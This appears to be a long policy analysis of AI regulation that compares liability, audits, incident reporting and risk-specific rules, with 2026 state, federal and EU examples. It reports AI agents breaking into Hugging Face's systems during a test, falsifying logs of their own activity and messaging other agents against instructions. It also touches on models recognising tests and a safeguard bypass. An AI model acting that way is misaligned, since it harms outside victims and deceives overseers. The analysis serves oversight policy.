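The table gives rough judgements about which risks each trigger can pick out.

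| Trigger | Good proxy for | Poor proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The first appearance of broad abilities, such as advanced hacking | Specialised biological tools, later and more efficient models, ordinary accidents |
| Training cost | The developer's ability to pay for compliance | Any risk over several years, because prices change |
| Company revenue | Ability to pay and, roughly, the number of customers an error could affect | Loss of control at a laboratory with no product |
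| Spending on AI development | Loss of control and theft of weights at leading companies | Misuse of small or open-weight models |
| Capability tests | Cyber misuse and, less reliably, biological misuse | Loss of control, if the model recognises the test |
| Setting of use | Accidents and unfair decisions | Private misuse and internal deployment |
| Size of audience | Misinformation and manipulation | Help with weapons, where one user is enough |

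Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford an audit than of how dangerous its models are. A company with $600 million in sales is not more likely to lose control of a model than one with $400 million, but it can more easily pay for an audit. Revenue is therefore a legitimate way to decide who must take on expensive duties, but low revenue is a weak reason to excuse a developer from reporting a serious incident, since a report costs little and may be the only way the government learns of it. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act rightly require incident reports from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

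## How rules could be matched to each kind of risk

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain that the press calls all of it "AI legislation". Journalists described both Colorado's law on biased decisions and California's SB 53 as landmark AI laws, although the two have almost nothing in common. Such coverage may lead lawmakers to conclude that one big AI bill would be enough. Curl and Rozenshtein think legislatures will need many, but they understand why politicians prefer a single high-profile bill, which can win more votes than a dozen narrow ones.

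### Seven places to intervene

A lawmaker who follows their method must decide which harm a law should address, which considerations should shape it, and who must act. They list seven considerations: whether to prevent a harm or respond to it, whether to restrict attackers or strengthen defenders, how a rule affects the concentration of power, how early to intervene, whether anyone can enforce the rule, who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool.

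The chain that runs from a computer chip to a harm has seven kinds of actor. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to phone an accountant and order a bank transfer, each of them could have done something about it:

1. **Chip designers and manufacturers** can refuse to sell to some buyers, but they can't tell which chips will help to clone a voice.
2. **Cloud providers** know who rents their computers and can cut a customer off at once.
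3. **Data suppliers** can leave out recordings of people who never agreed to their use.
4. **Model developers** can make a voice model refuse to copy anyone without proof of consent.
5. **Application deployers** can notice that one account has cloned 40 voices in a day.
6. **Enabling platforms** carry an AI output into the world. Here, the phone network can block the number and the bank can hold the payment.
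7. **End users** include the fraudster, whom the police can prosecute if they find him.

Google is a cloud provider, a data supplier (through YouTube), a developer and a deployer. *Mapping AI Policy* therefore attaches duties to roles, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. Regulating roles works better when the harm comes from one function, such as sorting job applications, while regulating the whole company works better when the harm comes from company-wide practices, such as poor security.

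The paper's list of harms is less useful here than its list of actors. The list of harms groups biological weapons and hacking together as security threats, and it leaves out harms that arise from creating AI systems. Curl and Rozenshtein intend that exclusion for environmental damage and copyright, but it leaves no obvious category for a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test.

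### Who should act

Rules that apply early in the chain restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones. A limit on chip sales holds back medical research and climate modelling as well as voice cloning, because they all use the same chips. Later in the chain, a bank can stop one payment and let the others through, but it has to examine every payment to do so. A large platform handles billions of transactions, so even a low error rate would affect millions of innocent customers.

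Early rules work best for harms that people can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as child sexual abuse material. They work badly for a fake clip of a mayor, which could be a joke or a fraud depending on who posted it and what the audience believed.

Acting early can also make sense when the law can't reach the person who directly causes the harm. A court can do little about an anonymous attacker abroad, but it can give orders to a company in its own country. Chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to regulate, because a single company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. But the more governments take advantage of this dependence, the more reason buyers have to develop alternatives.

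Curl and Rozenshtein draw the line between early and late just after data suppliers, which puts developers on the late side. Critics of frontier laws usually put them on the early side. Both placements are defensible, because a developer can see how people use its own chatbot but not what a hospital does with a rented model.

One principle from tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, would place responsibility for a harm on whoever in the chain of development and deployment can prevent it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

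Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same chatbot and it confuses two drugs with similar names. If each hospital paid $50,000 a year for a pharmacist to do an extra check, the total would be $50 million a year. If the developer could correct the model for $2 million, it should do so. But suppose the chatbot goes wrong at only one hospital, because that hospital records patients' weights in pounds and the software uses kilograms. The hospital can change a setting in an afternoon, whereas the developer would have to inspect 1,000 hospitals to find the problem. It is therefore cheapest for developers to prevent faults that many customers share, and for deployers to prevent faults specific to their own organizations.

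For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the principle may point to the end user. Taken literally, this is absurd for biological weapons, because a terrorist could prevent an attack at no cost by not carrying it out, but a law that relied on this would achieve very little. The cheapest preventer has to be somebody the law can influence, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein's separate question about enforcement matters so much.

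Sometimes the best response is to make the target harder to hurt. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend this wherever possible. They call it "armoring the sheep" instead of defanging the wolves, an image from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A hospital that fixes a security flaw in its network keeps out every attacker who would have used that flaw, with or without AI, while withholding a model stops only the attackers who can't find a substitute. Nuclear weapons are the standard exception, because no good defence against them exists and governments have to restrict the weapons themselves.

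### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

After choosing who should act, a lawmaker can order precautions in advance or make the actor pay for harm afterwards. Paying afterwards can also prevent harm, since a company that expects a large bill has a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine which approach works better:

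- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a company's assets, liability deters too little.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims can't identify the cause or don't find it worthwhile to sue, liability again deters too little.
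- **Running costs.** Courts act only when somebody has suffered harm, while inspectors have to check everyone, so liability is often cheaper to administer.

The second condition matters most for catastrophes. For example, a developer with $20 billion in assets might have a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance.

| | Society | The developer |
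|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $500 million | $100 million |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $500 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $200 million |

The precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the developer, because the developer would go bankrupt and never pay the other $80 billion. Liability alone therefore would not persuade it to take the precaution, even with perfect courts. The developer would need at least $60 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile. If it also had only an even chance of losing in court, the expected saving could never exceed $250 million, so it would decline the precaution however rich it was.

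A few AI companies could pay $100 billion, but none could pay for a severe pandemic. At $10 million a life, a fairly typical figure in American regulation, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers. Such a law would raise the chance that a company at fault has to pay, but it couldn't increase the company's ability to pay.

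Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would save $500 million from the precaution, so it would require the developer to take it, provided it could check compliance. Curl and Rozenshtein also mention an industry-wide compensation fund modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. But that act caps what the nuclear industry must pay, and a similar cap for AI would bring back some of the original problem.

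Small fines don't solve the problem either. The developer in the example saves $200 million by skipping the precaution. To deter this, a fine would have to exceed $200 million if inspectors always caught the omission, and $400 million if they caught it half the time. California can fine a developer at most $1 million each time the developer breaches its own safety framework. Even a certain fine won't work if it is that much smaller than the savings, though Curl and Rozenshtein are right that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine.

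A hospital group with $500 million in assets, by contrast, can pay in full for a deployment error that costs one family $1 million. If the chance of that error is the same 1 per cent, halving it is worth $5,000 to patients and $5,000 to the hospital. The hospital will therefore buy a $3,000 safety check and decline a $30,000 one, and both decisions are also right for society. A regulator that ordered the $30,000 check in every hospital would waste money that could have paid for nurses.

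Shavell's condition about knowledge makes the catastrophic case harder. Developers know far more about their models than any agency, so an agency that lists the required safeguards may choose the wrong ones. Yet liability still gives the developer in the example no financial reason to buy the precaution, even though the developer fully understands it. The agency's lack of knowledge favours rules that give it information, such as outside testing and incident reports, over a fixed list of safeguards.

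### Biological misuse

The damage from a biological attack is irreversible and could exceed any company's ability to pay, and punishment may not deter the attacker. These are reasons to favour rules that apply before any harm occurs. Experts can also recognise the most dangerous requests fairly easily, so it is sensible to start with rules for developers.

A rule could require the developer to test whether a new model gives novices substantial help in building a weapon, and to have outsiders check the work. If the model does, the developer could not release it to the public until its safeguards reduced that help to a level the regulator accepts. Laboratories with a legitimate need could get fuller access after proving who they are. For an open-weight model, the testers would have to assume somebody will remove the safeguards.

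The developer should also have to report, within 72 hours, a customer who repeatedly seeks help with a pathogen, even if no one has fallen ill. None of the three state laws requires this. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions, and Curl and Rozenshtein suggest extending that approach to online marketplaces that sell chemicals and laboratory equipment.

Companies that make DNA to order should have a separate duty to screen every order and every customer. Screening works whether the buyer got help from a frontier model, a specialised biological program or a textbook. The principle is to place a duty on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but this harm is severe enough to justify duties on both the developer and the DNA company. If each barrier independently stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only 4 per cent would get past both. The true figure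 would be higher, because someone skilled enough to deceive the developer is more likely than average to also deceive the DNA company.

### Cyber misuse

Refusals work less well against hacking, since defenders and attackers need the same help. The NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which suggests that the owners of the target networks can often prevent attacks most easily.

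The main rule should therefore require operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services to repair known flaws by a deadline. The US has a precedent in a 2021 order from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that required civilian government agencies to fix flaws attackers were already exploiting. But a legal requirement alone will not make a small hospital with no security staff secure. Public money, or free use of an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, would do more good there than a fine. Curl and Rozenshtein have such cases in mind when they warn that regulation is only one tool among many.

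Developers would still have duties before release, because they are the first to learn what a model can do. If a model passed an agreed level of hacking ability, the developer would have to give the operators of essential services and the maintainers of widely used software a head start before offering the model to everyone. The developer would also have to watch for customers who misuse the model. A head start is useful even if a rival releases an equally capable model six months later, as long as the defenders use the time. Attackers who are identified can be prosecuted under criminal law.

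### Loss of control in internal use

Only the developer can prevent harm during internal use, so the rule has to apply before that use begins, and also to some training runs.

It could require four things of any developer that lets a highly capable agent act on real computer systems:

- limit what the agent can reach
- keep records that the agent can't alter
- have staff on duty who can stop it
- report any unauthorised access to an outside system within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt

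The second requirement matters because some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own activity. The fourth would have removed any doubt about whether OpenAI had to report that incident to California. A regulator should be able to suspend the model's internal use until the company fixes the fault.

Liability has a larger role here than for biological misuse. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim has lawyers and can identify a defendant with plenty of money. A court could make the developer pay for the damage even if the developer had not been careless, which would give developers a reason to prevent small incidents as well as large ones. California's AB 316 goes part of the way by preventing defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. For an incident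 on the scale of the $100 billion example, liability would again be too weak without the duties imposed in advance.

### Accidents in hospitals and hiring

Here the main duties belong to the hospitals and employers that use the system. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that medical and employment regulators already have experience with these settings and can often act under existing law.

A hospital should have to test an AI system on its own past cases before using it on patients, and name a clinician who can overrule it. But the clinician may start approving whatever appears on the screen. Airports address a similar problem by occasionally inserting images of weapons into the scans that security staff examine. A hospital could insert known errors in the same way and measure how many its clinicians catch. The developer would have to disclose error rates and correct faults that many hospitals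 share. Injured patients could sue, and the threat should be a reasonably good deterrent because hospitals can afford to pay for most such injuries.

Hiring looks similar but fails Shavell's third condition. If an employer's system shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. In 1978, American regulators adopted the rule of thumb that any ratio below four fifths is a warning sign. But each rejected woman sees only her own rejection, so she has no evidence and probably no lawyer. Liability would deter very little until somebody compared the two groups' shortlisting rates.

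Employers should therefore have to make that comparison every year, keep the records for a regulator and tell applicants that an AI system assessed them. The law must also define fairness, because researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which conflict. The remedy for a biased system is to correct it and reconsider the people it rejected.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

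Judging whether an election deepfake is deceptive requires knowing the context, so the rule should apply to the people who spread it. American law also restricts this kind of rule the most. More than half of the states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require a label on it, but federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of California's law a month before the election. The challenger had made a mock campaign ad that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. The law would have allowed labeled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen. In January 2026, another federal court ruled against Hawaii's law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, which a satirical website had brought. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the courts reasoned that such broad laws could discourage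 protected speech, including parody and satire.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, that speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. A state that restricts speech because of its content must normally show that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose. Section 230, a federal law, also protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge in the Kohls case relied on it in 2025 to strike down a companion law that would have required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

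Courts are more likely to uphold a narrower rule. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore punish anyone who knowingly spreads a fabricated recording that gives the wrong polling date. It could also require a modest label on paid political advertisements that attribute invented words to a candidate, with an exception for obvious parody. The Court has upheld disclosure rules for political advertising, though a label about AI differs somewhat from a statement of who paid for the advertisement.

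This would leave many deceptive clips legal. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe, posted by an unpaid supporter, would fall outside both rules unless the candidate could win a defamation case. That would take far longer than the campaign. The quickest remedy is a correction from the candidate or, for false voting information, from election officials. Too much alarm about fakes can also help politicians dismiss authentic recordings as fake.

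### The rules side by side

The table brings the five cases together, with hospitals and hiring in separate rows because they need different remedies.

| Risk | Who must act | When | Rule | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Developers and DNA suppliers | Before public access, and at each DNA order | Test for help to novices, restrict dangerous help, screen customers and report suspicious ones | Delay or withdraw access, with penalties that don't depend on harm |
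| Cyber misuse | Operators of essential services, then developers | Continuously for operators, before release for developers | Repair known flaws by a deadline; give defenders a head start | Orders and public help for operators, account closure and prosecution for attackers |
| Loss of control in internal use | Developers | Before internal use, and during risky training | Limit access, protect records, keep staff able to intervene, report escapes | Suspend internal use; pay for outsiders' losses |
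| Accident in a hospital | The hospital, with the developer for shared faults | Before use on patients, and during use | Test on local cases and check that clinicians catch errors | Compensation |
| Unfair hiring system | The employer | During use | Compare results between groups, keep records, inform applicants | Correct the system and reconsider applicants |
| Election deepfake | The person or campaign that spreads it | At distribution | Ban knowing lies about how to vote; label paid advertisements | Rapid correction, then penalties |

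Developers have duties in four of the six rows, but they have sole responsibility only in the row on loss of control. The current state laws cover parts of the first three rows and leave the rest to other statutes.

### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act comes closer to this kind of matching than any other law now in force. It began as a law about particular uses of AI. When chatbots became popular, the EU, in CSIS's words, "scrambled to modify" it to address generative models. As a result, the Act has two main tracks.

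One track covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, watch for problems and assign a competent person to supervise the system. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a system for deciding which patients to treat first can become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

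The other track covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. It includes biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. The two tracks connect when a model is built into a product, because the model's developer must give the companies building on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Deepfakes fall under a separate disclosure duty, which is lighter for evident satire and other creative work.

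This division fits the table well, but it leaves two gaps. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the general-purpose track, as nearly happened in the Hugging Face incident. The high-risk track depends on a system's intended purpose, so an ordinary chatbot that a patient at home asks about a dose is probably not a high-risk medical system, and one wrong answer is too small to be a systemic risk.

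The tracks also have different timetables. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The new dates would be no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. If there had been a single set of duties, the missing standards might have delayed the rules on biological weapons too.

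### The Senate's duty of care

US senators, led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have instead been negotiating one broad duty for AI developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of certain models but would have to defend disputed decisions in federal court.

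A duty of care is flexible, because reasonable care against biological misuse can differ from reasonable care against a runaway agent. Developers would choose the precautions, which fits Shavell's point about knowledge. The duty's effect depends on when somebody enforces it. If victims could enforce it only after a disaster, the developer with $20 billion would still skip the $300 million precaution. One answer the senators have discussed, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), is to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. That would make the duty work much more like regulation.

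The power to block a release suits biological misuse, because the danger grows when the public gains access to a model, but it is poorly suited to loss of control. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the power would not have applied to it. The duty of care might still have covered the experiment, depending on whether a model in testing counts as a product.

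According to Stan, Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The bill would also override state AI laws, which could be a bad trade if it displaced rules on hiring or chatbots without replacing them. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. It was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

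### The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer bill

One of those three is the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November, proposing safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. In a statement from her office, Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

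According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft largely matches what the coalition behind ARI's September letter asked the Senate for, including a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place.

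The draft suits the risk of loss of control better than the Senate plan does. It requires testing before internal use, which is the right stage for the check, and its liability for unintended actions would have given Hugging Face a clear claim. Resident evaluators also narrow the gap between what the company knows and what the regulator knows. The draft uses advance standards for harms too large to pay for and liability for smaller ones, which is where each works best.

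It also addresses a structural risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit that binds all companies can achieve more than one developer's caution, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

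The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. By then, developers may have released several more generations of models. Companies might use the time to prepare, and CAISI would need some of it to hire evaluators, but simple duties such as incident reporting hardly need that long.

Of the other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify safety, whereas the SAFE draft relies on government testers.

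Powers to stop a model also need safeguards against mistakes, because wrongly blocking a model costs its developer money and deprives its users of a useful tool. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer ordered to stop a model could demand a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. For the developer in the earlier example, the maximum penalty for one violation would cancel out the $200 million saving in 20 days.

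All three bills concentrate on developers. They would do little to make a hospital repair its network, a DNA supplier screen its customers or an employer compare its shortlists, so lawmakers who wanted everything in the table would have to pass several other laws.

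## The case for common rules across risks

Matching a rule to each risk has drawbacks. Lawmakers must decide in advance which risks exist, and wherever two rules meet, a company can argue that neither applies. Some duties are also useful whatever the risk. For example, if a model reaches a computer that was off limits, the authorities need to know, whether the cause was a thief, a software fault or the model's own behavior.

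### Gaps between separate rules

Suppose Congress had given biological risk to a health agency, hacking to a cybersecurity agency and loss of control to a third body, each with its own reporting form. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the cybersecurity agency could have classified the incident as loss of control because there was no human attacker, while the third body could have classified it as hacking because the agents were taking a hacking test. A single duty to report unauthorised access to outside systems would have applied under either classification.

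Separate rules for each risk also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents left a message for other agents, although it was supposed to work alone. This was an early sign of the trouble that followed, but a legislator drafting a bill in 2024 would probably not have listed it as a risk.

SB 1047 had a clause on "other grave harms" that was meant to cover unforeseen risks, which the three state laws left out. Such a clause suits a reporting duty better than a penalty for causing harm. An unnecessary report takes a company a few hours, but a company that a court punishes for failing to prevent a harm the law never named has had no fair warning.

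This reasoning supports common duties to gather and share information. It supports common safeguards much less, since screening DNA orders, for example, does nothing about a runaway AI agent.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the thinking behind SB 53's common duties. It starts from an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that governments acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

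In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence for later laws. The companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined this "trust but verify" approach. If it works, lawmakers start with common duties and add rules for particular risks once they know what those rules should contain.

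That is a good plan if the evidence appears before the harm and somebody can check it. It suits cyberattacks fairly well, because small incidents are frequent and regulators can learn from each one. It is a poor fit for biological attacks, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. A state therefore can't wait for incident reports before deciding whether developers should test how much their models would help a novice carry one out.

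California also relies more on trust than on verification, since SB 53 does not require audits. Singer and colleagues accept that the state should do more. They want it to improve how it evaluates models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people who worked on their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Michael Chen is at the California office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

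### The first year of SB 53

The frameworks that companies have published under SB 53 vary greatly in depth. Bullock calls xAI's "barebones", with only a cursory, general account of how the company reduces risk, and says competitors' frameworks are typically more informative. xAI still complies with the law, which only requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more from xAI.

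Readers can learn something even from a thin framework by comparing it with a rival's. xAI's Grok 4.5 was also one of the two models whose safeguards FAR.AI defeated cheaply. One company is too few to establish that thin frameworks go with weak safeguards. That xAI has both should still interest a regulator, although SB 53 gives the regulator few ways to act on it.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers reported in 2026. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also accepts reports from the public. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the office doesn't have to publish an annual summary until 2027, and the summary will combine and anonymise the reports. Officials may share individual reports with legislators and federal agencies.

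SB 53 did not cover the year's best-known incident, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this omission a mistake.

Members of Congress have had to ask by letter for facts that belong in an incident report. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they ask whether anybody noticed unusual network traffic in Anthropic's test environments before 23 July, whether the company collected logs, and who was supposed to review them. They had already asked in August whether anyone noticed something odd, but Anthropic's reply did not address the question. OpenAI had quarantined its research model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to the letter, though SB 53 required neither step.

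Large developers may also send the state their summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months, the usual interval. The rule, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. A long enough interval could span the whole life of an internal model.

### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee's warning doesn't depend on what the company chooses to disclose, and employees need much the same protection whatever danger they have seen. SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, as National Law Review explains. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

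What an employee may disclose also matters. According to the law firm Akerman, SB 315 lets covered employees in Illinois report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The draft Great American AI Act would have protected only those who reported violations of federal law. Bullock calls this limit a serious defect, because building a frontier model can be dangerous but legal. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers "substantial and specific" dangers.

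Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the government in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Under the draft, the engineer's protection would have depended on whether the agents' access broke a federal law, which lawyers were still debating months later. Even the Illinois wording might not have protected the engineer, since it requires a link to catastrophic risk. A broader rule would protect any reasonable report of a serious danger to the public and let the agency decide what kind of danger it is.

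### Who pays and licenses the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 and the draft Great American AI Act both require outside audits, but they differ on what the auditor does and whom the auditor answers to.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The developer, which also pays | The developer |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody, though the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could also revoke the licence |
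| Conflicts of interest | The two may not share a financial interest | CAISI would write rules on conflicts and on disclosing who funds the auditor |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the act | Whether its precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, as well as compliance |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general can seek penalties for any violation, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million later | Unclear, unless the developer failed to hire an auditor or denied access to records |

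Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The ban on shared financial interests doesn't remove this incentive, because auditors still want to be hired again the next year. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated also paid them. A federal licence would help, because a lenient auditor could lose it and, as a result, all its other customers. Bullock thinks no state has the staff to run a complex audit programme for technology companies based elsewhere, and doesn't blame the drafters in Illinois.

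The draft's weakness is in what happens after an audit. A developer could hire a licensed auditor, open its records, receive a damning report and change nothing, perhaps without breaking any rule. The later FRONTIER Act has assessors refer imminent catastrophic risks to the commerce secretary, but most bad findings will be less serious than that.

In Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a bad audit finding can lead to a penalty. But the auditor measures the company against its own promises. A promise to test "where appropriate" is hard to break, so a company with a less detailed framework may pass more easily than a rival with a more detailed one. Audits of this kind give companies a reason to promise less unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the framework.

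Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the public will at least see what the auditor examined. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators for the required process, and urged the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said the supply of auditors was growing and included large international accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

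### Whether one audit can judge every risk

An accounting firm can check whether a company kept its promises about any of these risks. It can compare dates, read logs, interview staff and confirm that a test took place before a release. Judging whether the test was any good is harder, and the difficulty depends on the risk.

An auditor can test for hacking risk by hiring specialists to have the model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. A convincing test of biological risk may require a laboratory trial with novices, which takes months, so the auditor will often have to rely on written tests that may overstate the danger. A good result on a test for loss of control may only mean that the model recognised the test. The auditor would do better to examine whether staff could detect and stop a badly behaved agent, since that can be tested even if the model is behaving well.

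A single overall verdict could hide these differences. If a framework had 40 commitments, six on loss of control and the rest on hacking and biology, a company could break five of the six and keep all the others. It would still have kept 35 of the 40, or 87.5 per cent, and an auditor might call that substantial compliance. SB 315 requires the auditor to list material deviations, so a careful reader would find the problem. Requiring a separate verdict for each risk, with the auditor's level of confidence, would be safer. One firm could still manage the whole audit and bring in a virologist or a network specialist where necessary.

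### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had no rule for the specific risk that worried it and no general procedure for dealing with a dangerous model. When officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, they asked the National Security Agency to look at the findings. After that they believed they had "proof", according to the Politico report *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

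Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. In Politico's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

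Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to block all users, who lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

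Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying officials had given it only verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic objected that these were not grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. But it supported letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

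Fortune (2026) reports that officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The published evidence favours Anthropic, whose later tests found that every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, though the company also reports that government testers at CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

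Two days after the order, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift it and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June, four House members from both parties, including Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick to ask what the legal basis and technical evidence for the order were, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

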